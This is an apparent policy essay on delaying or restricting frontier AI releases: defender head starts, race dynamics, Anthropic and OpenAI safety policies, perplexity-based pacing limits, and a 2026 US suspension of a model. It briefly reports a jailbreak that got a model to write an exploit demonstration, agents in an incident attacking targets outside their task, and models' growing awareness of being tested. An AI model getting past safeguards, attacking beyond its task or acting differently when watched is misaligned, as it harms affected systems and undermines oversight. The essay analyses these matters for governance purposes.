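Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that restrictions can delay dangerous capabilities by a few months at most, and conclude that governments should spend that time preparing. They also accept that limiting access may help in the short run and that testing before release could give defenders time, so their position is closer to the case for a defender-first window than the contrast between resilience and restriction suggests. A delay achieves little if nobody uses it to strengthen defences. But a developer can't safely assume that strong defences exist when it publishes a model, since Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call governments' record on building them underwhelming.

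Their own sorting of policies is also a reason not to treat open weights as part of the safe option. They describe early warning systems, research funding and whistleblower protection as measures nobody will regret. They put open releases in a separate group of policies that would help if AI develops like earlier technologies but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. For that group, they advise proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. But nobody can recall weights that are already public, so a government could change course only on future models.

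People who think AI is not a normal technology can still support much of this programme. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that because AI is so unusual, it is too risky for defenders to slow down while their adversaries speed up.

### When a partial measure is worse than none

A partial measure can leave people worse off than doing nothing, most directly by hindering defenders more than attackers. A filter that refuses every request containing attack code will stop a beginner, but a professional criminal will switch to another model. The filter will also stop a security team during an emergency, as happened at Hugging Face.

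False assurance is harder to notice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attackers try to break into 100 companies a month and succeed half the time, for 50 break-ins. A new vetting scheme cuts the attempts to 80, but the companies hear that the model is now under control and put off their repairs, so 70% of attempts succeed. There are then 56 break-ins a month, six more than before the scheme. A developer that announces a safeguard should therefore say what it doesn't stop.

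A weak measure may also take the place of a better one. Legislators who have passed a law on AI may consider the subject closed, and companies that have paid to comply may resist changing it. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that restrictions on models will draw attention away from protecting hospitals and power grids. This argument is easy to abuse, because opponents of any modest step can claim to be waiting for a better one. It deserves weight only if someone can name the better measure and explain how the weaker one would prevent it.

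A partial measure is at its best when it is cheap, reversible and informative. Few measures are all three:

- Giving a hosted model to selected defenders, and recording how many flaws they repair, is reversible and informative. It is cheap only if the wait is short, because everyone else goes without.
- Public hosted access with limits on hacking requests costs most users little, and the developer can adjust it. It is informative if specialists regularly review a sample of the refusals.
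- A two-week delay with no planned tests is cheap and reversible but teaches nothing.
- Publishing weights with removable safeguards is cheap and gives researchers plenty to study, but the developer can't act on what they find.

The size of the jump in ability between models also matters. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses a game between an attacker and a defender to compare two ways of releasing a series of models from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview: both sides get each new model at once, or the defender gets it first and the attacker stays one generation behind. The defender's benefit from early access depended more on the gap between the two generations than on how capable the newest model was. When both sides always had the same model, attacks became more frequent as the models improved, rising from 0.27 to 0.34 on the game's scale, but the defender ended up slightly better off.

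Some of the inputs came from a panel of language models, so the exact figures are not very reliable. The general point is still plausible. If a new model is only slightly better than what attackers already have, a head start helps defenders little, and everyone else still has to wait.

### Conditions to set before the restriction starts

A developer that decides only afterwards what would have counted as success can justify almost any outcome. Before restricting a model that finds software flaws, it could write down and publish conditions like these, with numbers to suit the case:

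- It will widen access when outside testers have spent a month without finding a general way past the safeguards, and when repairs for the most serious flaws have reached 80% of users.
- It will tighten access if testers find a method that defeats the safeguards on many kinds of request, or if investigators trace an attack to an approved account.
- It will end the restriction early if a freely available model matches this one on tests chosen in advance.
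- On a fixed date, a named group that doesn't depend on the launch for its pay or promotion will review the evidence and publish its reasons.

The absence of known attacks is a poor condition for widening access to a model, because what it shows about safety depends on how likely anyone was to notice an attack. For a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous, a month with no known attacks lowers that chance to about 1% if a danger would have come to light nine times in ten, but only to about 9% if it would have come to light one time in ten. The developer should estimate that detection rate first, for instance by having testers carry out harmless mock attacks through approved accounts and counting how many its monitors detect.

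A developer also has to decide what happens if the review date passes without a decision. Frances Kelsey had to keep restarting the review period for thalidomide because US law then approved new drugs automatically if the FDA didn't act in time. For an irreversible step, such as publishing weights, the safer default is to wait for the reviewers' approval. Limits on a hosted model should lapse unless someone renews them, because the developer can reimpose them and the people they restrict may never learn what they missed.

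## Allowing for what other developers will do

A developer can set careful conditions for widening access to a model and then see a competitor release a similar one the next day. A common argument against withholding a model is therefore that someone less careful will release one like it. This argument depends on three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that rivals will soon match the model, that their releases will be less safe, and that holding back will not change what they do.

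### "Someone less careful will release it"

To show that rivals will soon match its model, a developer needs the rivals' results on the same tests. For Claude Mythos Preview, some of this evidence came within weeks, when GPT-5.5 completed one of the same simulated attacks. Open-weight models recently trailed by four to seven months. Whether that is "soon" depends on the planned delay. If a rival is five months behind, the developer has good reason to doubt the value of waiting a year, but little reason to doubt the value of waiting six weeks.

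Whether a rival's release will be less safe depends on who can use the model and how often testers get past its safeguards. There was good evidence of this kind about GLM-5.3, but developers know much less about each other's hosted models. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman acknowledge in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the company increasingly makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers have comparable standards. Without that knowledge, a company can't be sure that it is more careful than its rivals.

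An earlier, careful release may not reduce harm even if a rival's careless release is certain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers would do 2 units of harm a month with the careful developer's model and 10 with the rival's, which will arrive in three months. If the careful developer withholds its model, the total harm over a year is 9 × 10 = 90. If it releases the model immediately, attackers use it for three months and then switch to the rival's, so the total is 3 × 2 + 90 = 96. The release reduces harm only if it helps defenders prevent more than 6 of the later 90 units. Giving the model only to defenders might provide that help without most of the early harm.

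Rivals learn from the models that others release, so it is hard to support the claim that holding back changes nothing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. They can, for example, train on American models' answers or adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't do this.

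If American companies held their models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have older models to learn from, so the true gap might stay about the same. But a delay limits only what rivals learn from released models. Spies could still steal secrets, and researchers could still discuss ideas at parties.

Rivals may also copy a developer's caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had won them over, and that those companies then took more interest in the practices. Anthropic also argues that rivals would not follow if it paused alone. Both can be true, because a company may give up little by adopting a popular safety practice but could lose its lead by pausing.

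### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five developers each have a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one releases its model. For n developers who each make this mistake with probability p, the chance is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe to release, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 65%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. It can arise even if no developer is reckless, because the most optimistic one in effect decides for everyone.

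The formula assumes that developers err independently. If all five relied on one shared assessment with the same 10% error rate, the chance of any wrongful release would fall to 10%, but an error would lead all five to release. If they relied on the shared assessment half the time and judged independently otherwise, the chance would be about 25%.

Copying does more damage when it starts after the first release. Suppose the developers judge independently until one releases its model, and the others then release theirs because they take this as proof of safety or decide there is nothing left to protect. The chance of any wrongful release is still 41%, but the first now leads to four more, so the average number rises from 0.5 to about 2. The extra releases matter less for open weights, where a single release is already irreversible, than for hosted models, where each one gives attackers another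 set of safeguards to try.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should give weight to what the whole group would decide, even if they trust their own judgement. If the five developers followed a majority vote, they would make the wrong decision only if at least three of them were wrong at once, and the chance of that is less than 1%.

A rival's decision to withhold a model can also be evidence that similar models are dangerous. Suppose half of all such models are dangerous and every developer judges correctly 90% of the time. A developer that judges its model safe can be 90% confident that it is right. If it learns that an equally competent rival independently judged a similar model dangerous, its confidence should fall to 50%. But the developer has to know why the rival withheld its model, because a company may also do so when it lacks the computing power to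 serve customers.

Requiring everyone's agreement would create the opposite problem. If each of the five had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, at least one would block a safe release 41% of the time.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which replaced it on 24 February 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

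Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The US government had moved slowly on safety. A single company might also be unable to carry out the strictest measures, since RAND considered its highest security standard unachievable without help from national security agencies.

Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This is a version of the argument about a less careful rival, and its strength depends on how much Anthropic's research benefits the rest of the industry.

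Three commitments about competitors remain in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
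| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| One competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

"Highly capable" here means able to automate AI research. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if AI progress doubles in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because of such automation. A model that is dangerous only because it can break into computers doesn't trigger either commitment to delay.

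The commitments also do not cover what may be the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic would then have neither a clear lead nor careful rivals to match. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but does not promise to. None of the four revisions between February and July restored the old commitment.

Anthropic added a check on its own use of the argument about rivals. If a decision to proceed depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from competitors' models.

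### OpenAI's clause and the reaction to Anthropic's change

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its requirements, and judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

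OpenAI starts with strict requirements and may lower them after a rival's release, while Anthropic starts with weaker promises and strengthens them if it leads or if its rivals are careful. OpenAI's approach is easier for outsiders to check, because a rival's release is public and OpenAI has to announce its response. But under this approach, OpenAI's safeguards could be stronger than a very careless competitor's and still offer little protection.

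Anthropic's older policy also had an escape clause. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and that the second extended this to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. They conclude that the old commitments were always conditional in principle. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagrees, recalling that Anthropic employees never presented the policy as depending on other companies.

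Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They worried that Anthropic would become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They thought it better for the company to be honest about this than to retain the promise to pause and later invoke the escape clause, because that would give it a reason to play down the risks. They also valued the new risk reports, although Anthropic still does most of the assessment itself.

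In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed Anthropic's honesty but argued that people had relied on its earlier promises, and that breaking them made future coordination harder. A company that wants its rivals to join a mutual pause needs them to believe that it will keep its word.

### Whether Anthropic met its publication duty for Mythos

Six weeks after adopting the new policy, Anthropic faced a dispute over what the policy required. The February version required Anthropic to publish an analysis when it publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report. If Anthropic judged that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models, it had 30 days to publish an analysis.

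Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February and published its analysis on 7 April, 42 days later. One critic concluded that Anthropic had probably broken the rule on public deployment, because some partner companies apparently had the model weeks before the announcement. The critic was unsure whether Anthropic had missed the 30-day deadline for internal use.

Anthropic's own documents seemed to treat the April release to selected organisations as triggering the duty, and it is hard to see why earlier access for other partners would not. This counts against the natural defence that "public deployment" means access for the general public, and that only selected organisations had access. The 30-day deadline applied only if the internal model's added risk was significant, and Anthropic's description of the risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models" could be read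 either way.

Under the July version of the policy, the 30 days start when Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. The policy sets no deadline for that determination and does not define public deployment. The delay itself may have done no harm, but competitors could not rely on a shared agreement with terms this loose.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called on developers to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. Amodei's reasons were that AI was speeding up the development of new AI and that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet.

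Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic committed to doing immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for safety research.

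OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month to work on safety and security. Altman and Brockman later described the pause as a real competitive disadvantage and a reason for shared standards. It shows that a company can slow down even when its rivals don't, though OpenAI was responding to a serious recent incident.

At the end of November, Amodei announced further steps by Anthropic. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It would also wait 14 days after training a new leading model before using it in research to make later models more capable. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

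Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that only Anthropic knows when training was originally due to start, and that the company decides for itself when its safety work is finished. This is a fair criticism of the delay as a signal to rivals, but a weaker reason to doubt that the delay happened. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing for investors, where a false statement could have legal consequences.

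Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and raise those limits as safety improves. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. Because more capable models have become harder to monitor, the first test would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

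OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

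Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his own company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

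Comparisons reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* show how much this matters. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that stopped any model with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable.

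Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for closed models, the limit would at best roughly halve the pace of progress. It might slow progress less, because developers would put more effort into other kinds of improvement.

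Kaplan also worries that this effort could teach models to chase high scores instead of doing what people want, which can happen when the rewards in reinforcement learning are flawed. Anthropic's larger recent models scored lower for misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, so a limit on pretraining could steer developers away from safer models. Kaplan cautions that the models' growing awareness of being tested makes this trend harder to interpret.

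These are strong objections to a limit based on perplexity alone, but OpenAI proposed using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Kaplan also wants a mixture, including capability tests after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research. He also favours outside auditors working on site and a waiting period before developers use a new model to build its successor. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much weight to give perplexity.

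### Making an agreement checkable

Developers normally want their models to do well on tests, but under a capability limit they would gain from a poor result. A company could keep its measured loss high by training less on the kind of text in the test. An agreement would therefore need outside testers to choose the text, keep it secret and measure every company's models the same way.

Promises about timing need different evidence. To confirm that a company had postponed a training run, an evaluator would have to see the original plan and the records of what its computers were doing. To check the 14-day wait, the evaluator would also have to decide which projects counted as safety research, because Anthropic exempts those.

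Amodei considers resident evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the idea but finds that companies have so far given evaluators less access than an employee would have, partly to protect trade secrets. An evaluator with partial access can still do useful work, but it can't rule out violations where it isn't allowed to look.

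*AI breakout time* borrows an idea from the nuclear deal with Iran, which was meant to keep the country at least a year away from having a bomb. Controls on AI could likewise keep every developer some distance from a forbidden level of capability, giving others time to notice a violation and respond. Those designing the controls would have to decide whether to freeze each company at its current level or let those behind catch up. Freezing them would preserve the leader's advantage, which was one of the Soviet objections to the Baruch Plan.

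Competition law is another obstacle, because companies that agree to delay their products may look like a cartel. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of an antitrust investigation may deter even beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety testing. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants limited antitrust exemptions for safety work.

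### Developers outside the agreement

A developer that doesn't join could keep training while the members wait, win over the members' customers, or publish the weights of a model that the members would have offered only as a hosted service. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Sacks, a technology investor, raises a similar objection to an American regulator for AI. He argues that it would handicap the United States because China "will not adopt the same constraints".

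How much ground the members would lose depends on what they restrict. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or automated research to make American developers lose a large part of their lead, but probably not all of it. They would keep some of it partly because each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If a step takes ten times as much, for example, a company that gives up half its computing power falls only about a third of a step behind. Delaying only the release of models would reduce the lead less, since it would also leave outsiders with less to copy.

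The lead also limits how long the members could safely slow down without China. ChinaTalk estimates the lead at six to seven months now, or up to 14 months if Chinese developers could no longer follow. Fourteen months might cover the shorter end of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and that slowing down for that long would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that the United States is serious, and resume it slowly if negotiations failed.

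Members would also have to decide in advance what to do if an outsider passed their limit. If the agreement ended when that happened, the least careful developer could free all the members from their limits. Members could instead give their strongest models to defenders first, and keep the other limits until they had tested what the outsider's model could do.

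## When a government makes the decision

Developers that agree to slow down can't force other developers to join them, but a government can order a company to withdraw a model or press it to delay releasing one. The US government did both in June 2026, before it had finished writing any rules for doing so.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the tests to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days.

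The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together. Many news reports wrongly described this as 30 days before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners may have the model before everyone else does.

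The order also told agencies to set up a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. Without such help, 30 days is enough time to test a model but not to protect many systems from it. Under Commey's formula with the baseline rates, a typical defender given a 30-day head start has only about an 18% chance of finishing repairs before attackers have a substitute or the 30 days end.

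Under one clause, the section on advanced models cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. The president gave up little by including this clause because, as Just Security explains, he would have needed an existing statute or a new one to require licensing, and the order relied on neither.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department told it by letter to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

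Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the method could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak.

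Anthropic later tested that claim, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight of the other models it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. If they were right, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. Officials may have feared that worse jailbreaks would follow, but they never published their evidence. Their order also took Mythos 5 away from defenders who were using it to find flaws.

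On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique. The classifier also flagged more of ordinary users' harmless requests during routine programming.

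Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and staff and computing power for testing. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the letter lifting the controls limited Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. The two sides negotiated these terms privately, so another developer could not tell what it would have to offer in the same position.

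### GPT-5.6 and the framework nobody outside could read

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 that same month, but two White House offices asked it to begin with a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent officials the names of proposed customers and that the officials responded.

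OpenAI complied on 26 June but objected publicly. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and defenders. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

The standard officials applied is hard to work out. OpenAI had not rated GPT-5.6 Critical for cybersecurity. In tests on browsers, the model found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete one. Two months later OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra, which it did rate Critical, for government review and then released it to the public in phases. Officials may have thought Astra's safeguards were much better, or they may have become less cautious, but nobody outside the process can tell which.

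The administration finished its framework by early August and told a handful of companies on 4 August that it would not publish the framework. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports a worry that companies left out of that briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Neither the government nor the developers have to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

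In mid-October, outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. Officials then declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

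### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

American export law covers knowledge as well as goods. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). The Commerce Department can also notify a single company by letter that it now needs an export licence, without first issuing a public rule. It has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

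Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguishes three things officials might be trying to control: a model's weights, its answers, and access to it. The weights fit the law best, since they are the technology itself. But people who use a hosted model never receive its weights, so controlling the weights would affect mainly Anthropic's foreign employees, including researchers who might be needed to repair the safeguards. Some answers could count as controlled technology, such as those containing information necessary to build hacking tools, but the letter named the two models, not any kind of answer.

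Access is the hardest to classify as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls, and said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members doubted existing law covered it.

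The department could reply that access does transfer technology, because a foreign company can train its own model on the answers. The law review compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed export rule doesn't cover object code. The comparison is reasonable, but it may understate how much a rival learns from a model's answers. If ChinaTalk is right that Chinese developers would be about twice as far behind without American models to follow, the transfer is substantial. That is a good argument for changing the law, but a weaker argument that the present law already covers access.

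Other powers fit no better:

- The Biden administration had put model weights on the list of controlled exports, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025.
- Emergency sanctions powers already reach some cloud services for Russia, but Congress exempted "informational materials" from them, and a model's answers may qualify.
- A 1950 law, the Defense Production Act, gives presidents broad authority over industry for national defence, but the administration has not invoked it to make developers submit their models.

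A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the question for another case, much as the relaxation of encryption controls did in 2000.

Even if the order was lawful, export control was a poor tool because it restricts access by nationality rather than intent. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, a criminal in Ohio could have kept using Fable 5 while a hospital in France lost access.

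### What free-speech law might require

The First Amendment to the US Constitution makes it especially hard for the government to require a licence for speech. Salib (2024) argues that a model's answers are not protected speech, because neither the developer nor the user has conceived or endorsed them, although rules on tools that people use to express themselves still receive some scrutiny. An article on the legal site Lawfare similarly argues that limits on weights target what the weights can do rather than any message in them.

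Another Lawfare article argues instead that language models are models of expression and have a strong claim to full protection. If so, courts would apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must have a compelling reason and restrict no more than necessary. Preventing serious cyberattacks would probably count as a compelling reason. The order of 12 June would be harder to justify under the second requirement, because it stopped people from using Fable 5 to write poems as well as exploits.

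*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required film censors to decide quickly, take the matter to court themselves and prove that the film was not protected speech.

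A government would find those rules hard to meet for AI. Developers and testers often conclude only that they can't rule out a dangerous ability, and a government that had to prove the danger would lose some of those cases. The difficulty is greatest for open weights. The free-speech claim is stronger for publishing weights than for running a service, because it looks more like publishing a book, but publishing weights is also the only kind of release that nobody can undo.

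### Whether Congress should create a power to block releases

Critics with very different politics describe the American system as licensing in all but name. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes this argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, as does the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The best evidence for it is that the administration asked Anthropic to pause its models, Anthropic declined, and the order came soon afterwards, as every other developer could see.

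OpenAI's case is less clear. Axios' source said that the company had begun working with officials on GPT-5.6 before the action against Anthropic, and that officials intervened because of how capable the model was. OpenAI might therefore have agreed to a limited launch without any threat, but it also had good reason not to risk the consequences of refusing.

Few of these critics object to government testing itself. De Mooy (2026) begins *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* by accepting that security review before release is reasonable for dual-use technology. Intelligence agencies know things about attackers that a developer doesn't, and they can warn a power company about a model that threatens its systems before the model reaches the public. This is a strong argument for giving agencies early access, but it doesn't establish that the same officials should be able to stop the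 release.

Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, through a process set out in law. Rozenshtein thinks Congress must act if officials are going to decide when models are available. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test models and perhaps license them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that licensing may be necessary but calls what Washington did the worst version of it.

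The main objection is that officials would abuse the power. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a federal judge found that designation unconstitutional. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other. A less obvious danger, which Just Security expects, is that large developers will help write the rules and then use their insider status to keep smaller competitors out.

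The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* concludes that restricting access does more harm than good in the long run, partly because other countries may turn to Chinese models instead. French President Macron warned at a June summit that American AI companies would suffer if their government could cut off access overnight, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

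These are serious objections to giving officials wide discretion, but the administration has shown that it can exercise such discretion without a new law. Congress would therefore be deciding whether to limit that discretion. A bad statute could still make matters worse by giving an improvised practice a firm legal basis. Whether a statute would help depends on what officials would have to show before using the power.

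### Drug approval as a model

Before the June order, some officials compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press. The order rejected mandatory approval, but *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that it still laid the foundation for such a system with a government test of when a model has become dangerous.

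A drug trial is simpler to design than a trial of a model. Doctors give patients one drug for one illness and record what happens. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and misuse would mostly harm people who don't use it. Testers can measure what the model does without safeguards, how much work it takes to get past them, whether the model stays within its instructions, and how much it helps a novice, but these tests don't show how many attacks would follow a release.

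A small public trial wouldn't count them either, because it would probably miss the rare attacker, just as drug trials miss rare side effects.

A second difficulty is that a long review can't keep up with new releases. Drug trials often take years, but OpenAI moved from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6.2 between July and November. A year-long review of GPT-5.6 would still be under way with both successors already on sale. A month is more realistic for laboratory tests. In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic, government testers and private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards.

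A drug also stays the same after approval, while a hosted model's safeguards change constantly. Anthropic's repair would have taken longer if the classifier it trained in June had needed new approval. But if changes needed no approval, a developer could pass the review and then loosen its safeguards. A sensible rule would let developers tighten safeguards at once and require review before they loosened them substantially or trained the model to do more.

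The government must then decide what counts as a pass. The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks for a stated use, but nobody can add up the benefits of a general-purpose model. Requiring that a model have no jailbreaks would probably fail every model, since Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently meet that standard. Requiring only that a model be no more dangerous than its competitors would let the total risk keep rising. Regulators could instead require that testers find no general way past the safeguards in a fixed number of expert hours, with more hours for more capable models. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, but developers could plan for it and critics could challenge it.

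Requiring government approval makes most sense before a developer publishes weights, because a regulator can't recall them afterward. But the requirement would bind only companies within the regulator's reach. An American agency could have delayed Fable 5 but not Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3.

### Laws that require disclosure

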